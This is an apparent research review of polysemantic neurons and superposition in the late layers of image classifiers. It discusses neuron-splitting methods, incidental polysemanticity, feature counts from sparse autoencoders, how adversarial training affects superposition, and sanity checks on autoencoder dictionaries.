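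Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, searched for polysemantic units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They counted a unit as relevant to a class if it contributed more than 3% of the total attribution to the class's logit in over 75% of that class's training images. A unit relevant to two classes might detect something they share, such as fur. To rule this out, the researchers computed which units in the preceding layer activated the unit for each class. They called the unit polysemantic if the cosine between these two patterns was below 0.5.

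Unit 1660 is relevant to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and the cosine between its two input patterns is 0.47. Hesse and colleagues divided its incoming weights between one new unit for clocks and another for cauliflowers, and added a third unit to correct for weights that the first two share. The network's output stayed the same. Across all the polysemantic units they found, the new unit for the class in the image had an average activation of 114% to 125% of the original unit's, while the new unit for the other class had −21% to −9%.

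This shows that units can be polysemantic even in a layer with about twice as many units as classes. It is less clear how common such units are, because the researchers chose the thresholds by hand and don't report how many of the 2,048 units met them. The clock example only narrowly met the thresholds. But for almost all pairs of classes below the threshold, the class names were also far apart in WordNet, so the test seems to select unrelated classes.

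Two class vectors can share a unit and still be orthogonal. If both have a large positive weight for unit 1660, that unit adds a positive amount to their dot product, but the other 2,047 units can cancel it. Some units that seem mixed may also detect related things. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes a ResNet feature that covers both the tail and the paws of a squirrel, which is a much weaker case of polysemanticity than a feature that covers both clocks and cauliflowers.

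A newer method, from *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), also splits units without changing the network's output, and needs neither class labels nor a correcting unit. It collects the image regions that activate a unit most strongly and computes how much each unit in the preceding layer contributed. It then groups similar patterns of contributions and divides the unit's incoming weights among new units, one per group. The new units' values add up exactly to the original value before any activation function is applied.

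They used the method on several networks, including DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. In one example, they split a last-layer neuron that responds to unrelated images into units with more coherent responses. Late layers can therefore contain polysemantic units even when a network isn't trained to predict classes. The method assumes that different concepts reach a unit through different units in the preceding layer, so it may miss concepts that were already mixed there.

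### How two features can share a neuron by chance

Polysemantic neurons have several possible causes besides superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three: orthogonal features that don't align with neurons, features that don't correspond to directions, and representations that combine parts without separate features. Random initialization can also cause polysemanticity, even when neurons outnumber features.

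*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report of the work in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, explains this mechanism in an autoencoder similar to the toy model of superposition. The model has N features and d ≥ N hidden neurons. Each training example contains exactly one feature. At the start, each feature has a small random weight to every neuron. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

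Apart from constant factors and interference from other features, the weight of feature i to neuron k changes at the rate

(1 − |Wᵢ|²) Wᵢₖ − λ sign(Wᵢₖ).

The first term strengthens every weight in proportion to its size, as long as the feature's direction is shorter than 1. The second term pulls every weight towards zero at the same speed. Weights larger than λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²) in absolute value therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. As the direction's length approaches 1, this threshold rises and more weights shrink to zero, until usually only the largest is left. The number of nonzero weights falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where t is the training time, and reaches about one when t is 1/λ. A feature therefore tends to end up on the neuron it happened to be most strongly connected to at the start.

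When two features start with their strongest connections to the same neuron and their weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false signal for the other, and training reduces one or both weights until the features no longer share the neuron. If the signs differ, the output ReLU removes the interference and the neuron stays polysemantic.

For 256 features, the earlier estimate of N²/4d shared neurons gives about 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 16 in a layer of 1,024. Experiments with widths from 256 to 4,096 agreed with the formula.

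Adding width is therefore an inefficient way to avoid shared neurons. With 1,000 features, the formula predicts about 122 shared neurons in a layer of 2,048 neurons, and still one in a layer of 250,000. But giving each feature its own orthogonal direction takes only 1,000 dimensions.

These numbers don't apply directly to a ResNet-50. Its penultimate activations come from a ReLU and are never negative, so two features can't share a unit by using opposite signs. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that two features could instead share a unit if they never occur in the same context, with the network using the context to tell them apart. That would fit unit 1660 better, since other units can indicate whether a picture shows a clock or a cauliflower.

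The penalty on activations is also uncommon in practice, but *What Causes Polysemanticity?* identifies noise in the neurons as another possible cause, so the effect doesn't depend on this penalty alone. It is still unknown how many polysemantic units in real image classifiers arise by chance.

Incidental polysemanticity meets Prieto and colleagues' broader definition of superposition but not the strict one, because the features don't outnumber the dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that a list of neuron labels doesn't show how many features a decoder can recover or the angles between their directions. If a decoder could recover more than d features from a layer with d dimensions, that would be evidence of superposition in the strict sense.

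The cause of polysemanticity also affects how to remove it. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing to train. The copies might then diverge until each represents one feature. The paper does not test this experimentally.

### More neurons with the same number of weights

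If interference between features reduces accuracy, spreading the same number of weights over more neurons might help. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2026), using small classifiers whose only hidden layer is also the penultimate layer. After 25 epochs of training, they replaced each hidden neuron with several new ones and divided its incoming weights among them, so that no two of these shared an input. They removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights constant, then trained the expanded network and the original for another 25 epochs.

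They began with a task in which the features are known. The input is a list of true or false values, and the answer is "yes" if all the values in at least one group of four are true. Each group counts as a feature. After longer training than in the other experiments, a network with eight neurons and eight groups was 78.7% accurate. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random.

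Interference also fell. The total capacity of the eight features, measured with the toy model's formula, rose from 3.9 to 7.0 when groups stayed together and to 6.8 with random splits.

Spare width alone did not make training give each feature its own direction. With eight neurons and only three groups, the features in the original network still overlapped, with a total capacity of 1.9 out of a possible 3. Splitting the neurons raised it to 2.7 or 2.8. However, every group leads to the same answer, so separating them does little to improve the network's output.

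For images, Kong and colleagues used embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, as fixed inputs to the small classifier. The results for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with random splits, were:

| Width d before splitting | Original accuracy | Accuracy after splitting | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% | 18.6 |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% | 8.1 |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% | 3.1 |
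| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 0.7 |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.8% | 0.2 |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% | 0.1 |

The gains had almost disappeared by 64 neurons, before the layer had one neuron per class. They were similarly small at 128 neurons when the researchers trained a convolutional network together with the classifier instead of using fixed embeddings. In these tasks, interference seems to reduce a layer's accuracy very little once it has more units than classes. Such a layer could still have superposition, because features can overlap without causing many errors.

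It is also uncertain how much of the improvement in narrow layers comes from reduced interference. On the image tasks, Kong and colleagues measured interference by the average cosine between the neurons' incoming weights. Part of the drop in this average is automatic, because new neurons made from the same original share no inputs and are therefore orthogonal. A control experiment provides better evidence. With the same number of neurons and weights, accuracy was generally lower when the new neurons could share inputs than when their inputs were separate. With many new neurons per original, it fell below that of the unsplit network. Adding neurons was therefore not enough by itself, although the control networks could also lose some inputs entirely.

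Finally, Kong and colleagues varied the number of classes. With 25 neurons, random splitting improved accuracy by 0.15 points with 40 classes of CIFAR-100 and by 0.93 points with all 100. This agrees with the idea that more features create more interference. But the researchers acknowledge that the number of classes is only a proxy for the number of features, which they couldn't count directly in the image tasks.

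## What do sparse autoencoders show about superposition in late layers?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to count features that nobody has named. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few directions at a time. In image classifiers, these counts suggest that the number of features in a late layer depends on the layer's width, the difficulty of the task and the training method. They provide little evidence that the late layers of an ordinary ten-class ResNet hold more features than dimensions. However, the counts also depend on the autoencoder's settings, and two studies that used different measures reached different conclusions about whether training a network to resist attacks reduces superposition.

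### Finding features without labels

A layer of d units has at most d principal components, so they can't show whether the layer holds more than d features. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of M directions, called a dictionary, where M is usually several times d.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a standard version with two steps. An encoder first turns the layer's activations h into one number for each dictionary direction:

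zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The vector eᵢ and the constant bᵢ are learned. A decoder then adds up the dictionary directions vᵢ, each multiplied by its number:

h′ = Σ zᵢ vᵢ

Training minimises the average of

|h − h′|² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most of the zᵢ at zero for any one input, and λ sets its strength. The training uses no labels.

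The penalty favours a dictionary whose directions match the network's features. Suppose that a layer of two units represents three features in directions 120 degrees apart, one of them pointing up, and that each input activates one feature with strength 1. A dictionary of four directions (left, right, up and down) can rebuild every activation exactly, but for two of the three features it has to combine two directions, with a total strength of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. A dictionary of the three feature directions is just as accurate and needs a total strength of only 1 for each input, so its penalty is lower.

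### From a dictionary to a feature count

The simplest count would be the number of dictionary directions that ever become active. This would give a direction that responds to one image in 10,000 the same weight as one that responds to every second image. Bereska and colleagues instead calculate each direction's share of the total activation over many inputs:

pᵢ = (sum of |zᵢ| over all inputs) / (sum of |zⱼ| over all inputs and all j)

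They then take the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is larger when activation is spread more evenly. The number of effective features is F = e^H, which equals k when k directions have equal shares and the rest have none. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the width d and interpret a ratio above 1 as superposition.

The two-unit layer with three features gives these values:

| Dictionary | Use of the features | Shares | F | F/d |
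|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three feature directions | Equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| The three feature directions | One feature dominates | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Left, right, up and down | Equal | 0.27, 0.27, 0.23, 0.23 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

In the second row the ratio is below 1, although three directions in two dimensions can't all be orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues' definition would count any three features represented in this space as superposition, so the measure differs from it. Bereska and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones, because most are rarely active. The third row shows that a dictionary can reconstruct the activations perfectly but still miss the true features and give the wrong count.

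The formula also gives a baseline for classifiers. If a layer had collapsed completely and its dictionary had one direction for each of K equally common classes, F would be about K. The ratio would be 0.02 for ten classes in 512 units, and 0.49 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes in the 2,048 units of a ResNet-50. A higher ratio would suggest that the layer also represents other features, if the dictionary is accurate.

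### Checking the count against known features

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each compressed 20 features into five units, with a sparsity between 0.001 and 0.999. The researchers calculated the amount of superposition from each model's weights. They then estimated it from the activations alone, as they would have to with a real network, by training an autoencoder with 40 dictionary directions. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94.

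This is good evidence that the measure can rank networks by their superposition, at least when features are directions that add together. It is weaker evidence that any single value is right, because a measure that always doubled the true value would still correlate perfectly with it.

The count also has to stay stable as the dictionary grows. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter. They trained networks with 64 hidden units on a task that involves only a few meaningful features, and varied the dictionary from half the layer's width to 16 times its width. When the penalty weight λ was 0.1 or 1, the count levelled off. When λ was 0.01, it kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into smaller and smaller pieces. When λ was 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

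Bereska and colleagues therefore warn against reading F as a literal number of features. They recommend comparing networks analysed with identical autoencoder settings. Even then, the penalty may not affect every network equally. If one network's activations are twice as large as another's, its reconstruction error is four times as large but its penalty is only twice as large, so the same λ has a weaker effect.

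Outside the toy models, dropout (randomly switching off units) cut the number of effective features by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature then has to occupy several neurons as a backup, leaving room for fewer features. If so, dropout can make neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition. In small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, the ratio rose to about 1, but no higher, as the researchers narrowed the layer. Further narrowing made the networks fail. These tasks use most of their features on every input, so they lack the sparsity that keeps interference from superposition low.

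### Adversarial training in image classifiers

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks easier to attack, because small amounts of interference from many features can add up. If this is the main source of vulnerability, networks that resist attacks should have less superposition.

Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction with adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training images to increase the loss and the network learns to label the altered images correctly. They trained small fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with two, three, five or ten classes, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained a separate autoencoder on each layer, with four times as many dictionary directions as the layer had dimensions. In convolutional layers, they treated each position in the image as a separate example and used the number of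 channels as d.

| Network and task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Small networks, three classes | More with weak attacks, fewer with strong ones |
| Small networks, ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| One hidden layer of 8 or 32 units, MNIST | Fewer, for any number of classes |
| One hidden layer of 128 or 512 units, MNIST | More, even with ten classes in the widest layer |
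| ResNet-18, first layer and first stage | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, last two stages | Up to four times as many |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of the width, last two stages | No increase |

A stage is one of the four groups of residual blocks in a ResNet. Fashion-MNIST, which is harder than MNIST but has the same number of classes, gave larger reductions. Bereska and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the task's difficulty relative to the network's capacity. Networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while networks short of capacity keep fewer features.

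The number of units per class doesn't predict how adversarial training changes the number of features. In the networks with one hidden layer, which is also the penultimate layer, the number of features fell with 32 units and two classes (16 units per class) and grew with 512 units and ten classes (about 51 per class). The last stage of the quarter-width ResNet had 32 channels, three times the number of classes, but showed no increase. A layer can therefore respond as if it were short of capacity even when it has several times as many units as classes. This fits the idea that features other than classes take up capacity, although the measure doesn't identify those features.

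Neural collapse may also explain the increase in wide late layers. An ordinary ResNet-18 collapses on CIFAR-10, but adversarial training is a harder problem and may leave more variation within each class. The autoencoder would count that variation as extra features whether or not the network uses it to resist attacks.

The evidence is also uneven. Results were statistically significant for convolutional networks but weaker for comparable fully connected networks (p-value of about 0.09). Some networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, which the explanation based on task difficulty doesn't predict. The trend with width in the ResNet-18 is based on only four widths.

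### An upper limit for the last stages of a ResNet

These comparisons show how the number of features changes, but superposition depends on the ratio F/d. Bereska and colleagues don't report this ratio for image classifiers, only feature counts relative to an ordinarily trained network. Their settings do imply an upper limit on F/d.

A dictionary with 4d directions can't contain more than 4d effective features, so F/d is at most 4. If adversarial training multiplied F by four in some layer, F/d in the ordinary network was at most about 1 there, and it would reach 1 only if the robust network used every dictionary direction equally. Real networks use directions much less evenly. In a layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 active directions amounted to only 5,600 effective features. F/d in that layer of the ordinary ResNet-18 was therefore probably well below 1.

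This calculation is the most direct evidence from these experiments on whether late layers use superposition. It suggests that the ordinary ResNet-18 had none, by this measure, in the layer with the fourfold increase. But a larger dictionary might give a higher ratio, and many weak or rare features could share dimensions without raising F much. The result also covers only activations at single positions in the image. The network averages these to get its penultimate activations, which combine features from the whole image.

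The measure can give much higher ratios in other networks. Pythia-70M had 5,600 effective features in a space of 512 dimensions, a ratio of about 11. Part of the difference comes from the autoencoder's settings, which gave it 64 dictionary directions per dimension. The number of features in Pythia-70M rose and fell with depth, much as intrinsic dimension does in image classifiers.

### Reconstruction error in ImageNet networks

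Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reached the opposite conclusion about adversarial training. They began with toy models that represent 100 features with 20 units. Models with more superposition were easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the example they examined in detail, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Vulnerability also depended on how the features were arranged, and it dropped when they formed opposite pairs.

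The comparison on real networks used ResNet18 models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with attacks of four strengths, including zero. Autoencoders were trained on the output of each of the four stages, with eight dictionary directions per dimension. They kept only the 8, 16 or 32 largest zᵢ and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising the zᵢ. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately.

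Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition. With more superposition, a dictionary of fixed size has to cover more features, and more features are active on each image. Overlap also makes it harder for the encoder to detect which features are present. They acknowledge that reconstruction error is only a proxy, but they know of no other change in the networks that would explain the result.

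One such change would be a fall in the number of features active at once. Suppose an image activates 40 features equally strongly, all in orthogonal directions. An autoencoder limited to 32 directions misses eight of them, which account for a fifth of the squared length of the activations. If adversarial training cuts the number of active features to 30, the error can fall to zero, even though the layer had no superposition before or after. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations, which rules out differences in overall scale as the cause, but not a fall in the number of active features.

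Attacks also activated more dictionary directions. In the last stage, the average number of active directions rose from 126 on unaltered images to 351 under a strong multi-step attack, but only to 128 under a weaker single-step attack. We would expect the larger increase if attacks exploit interference. It could also arise because attacked images produce activations unlike those in the autoencoder's training data, and a dictionary may need more directions to reconstruct them.

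The paper is inconsistent about how wide these layers are. It calls the networks ResNet18 throughout but lists the stage widths as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are those of a ResNet-50. The last stage of a standard ResNet-18 has only 512 channels, too few for 1,000 orthogonal class directions. If the networks are standard ResNet-18s, the experiment can't show what happens in a layer with more dimensions than classes.

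### Can both results be right?

In their survey, Shi and colleagues compare the two studies and conclude that superposition clearly contributes to vulnerability in controlled examples. How often it does so in ordinary deep networks is still unknown.

The two results may be compatible because the tasks differ. A ResNet-18 is probably short of capacity on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but has much more to spare on CIFAR-10. Bereska and colleagues would therefore expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features on ImageNet, as Gorton and Lewis report. Neither study tested this explanation by using the same measure on both datasets.

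The measures can also disagree about a single network. Imagine a layer of 30 units before and after adversarial training, with features that are all equally strong and equally common:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 20 | 40 |
| Features active on each image | 10 | 5 |
| Effective features per dimension | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Share of activation missed with eight active directions | 20% | 0% |

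The values assume an ideal dictionary and features that are orthogonal before training. Superposition has appeared according to Bereska and colleagues' count, but has decreased according to Gorton and Lewis's reconstruction error. The count is right in this example, because 40 features can't all be orthogonal in 30 dimensions. Reconstruction error mostly reflects how many features are active together, and that number can fall while the total number of features rises.

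### Split, absorbed and merged features

Both measures depend on dictionary directions corresponding to the network's features. Shi and colleagues list several ways this correspondence can fail, even when an autoencoder meets its training objective well.

An autoencoder may split one feature into many. Shi and colleagues give an example from Makelov and colleagues in which the data form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there are only two underlying features. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 directions has a lower sum of error and penalty than the best dictionary of two. Late layers of classifiers may have the same problem, because their activations also cluster around class means. An autoencoder could then use many directions to describe the small variation within each class, and F would be too high.

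Hierarchical features create a different problem, called absorption. Suppose a layer represents "dog" and "beagle" in orthogonal directions, and both are active with strength 1 on every picture of a beagle. A faithful dictionary needs two active directions for a beagle, with a total strength of 2. The autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty by using one direction for other dogs and another, halfway between the two features, for beagles. This lowers the total for a beagle to 1.41 and keeps the reconstruction perfect. But the two dictionary directions have a cosine of 0.71, so the network's features appear to overlap when they are actually orthogonal. Bereska and colleagues used the same vectors in the encoder and decoder, which can prevent absorption because the "dog" direction then also activates on beagles.

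Autoencoders can also merge features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, reconstruction can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Neural collapse makes merging more likely. If all images of zebras have nearly the same activations, stripes and hooves can't appear as separate features unless other classes share one of them. Merging would make F too low, so F could be either too high or too low in a late layer.

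Some features may also need more than one direction. Fel and colleagues (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, recovered concepts in image models, including InceptionV1, as small groups of dimensions instead of single directions. An ordinary dictionary can cover such a group with many overlapping directions, which again inflates the feature count.

### Dictionaries that stay close to random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

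When some features were much more common than others, all four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. Gorton and Lewis used the fourth type for their reconstruction comparison, but even it missed more than half of the features in the first setting, which is more realistic.

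Korznikov and colleagues then turned to language models, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose dictionary directions had to stay close to their random starting positions, with a cosine of at least 0.8. The restricted versions performed nearly as well:

| Test | Directions kept near random | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
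| How well a description predicts when a direction is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a named concept from one direction | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A dictionary with tens of thousands of directions will contain some that match a concept by chance, and a trained encoder can select useful directions from a random set. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the network's own features.

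Korznikov and colleagues present this result as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. A cosine of 0.8 still allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, and the rest of the autoencoder trained normally. When they fixed the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 0.58. Shi and colleagues also describe a test of how well autoencoders can control a language model's behaviour, in which one with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

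A similar control would help interpret the counts from image classifiers. Researchers could calculate F for a late layer with a trained dictionary and again with one kept close to random. If adversarial training changed both counts by the same factor, the change would reflect how activations are spread through the layer, whether or not the dictionary had found the network's features. If only the trained dictionary's count changed, the case for additional features would be stronger.
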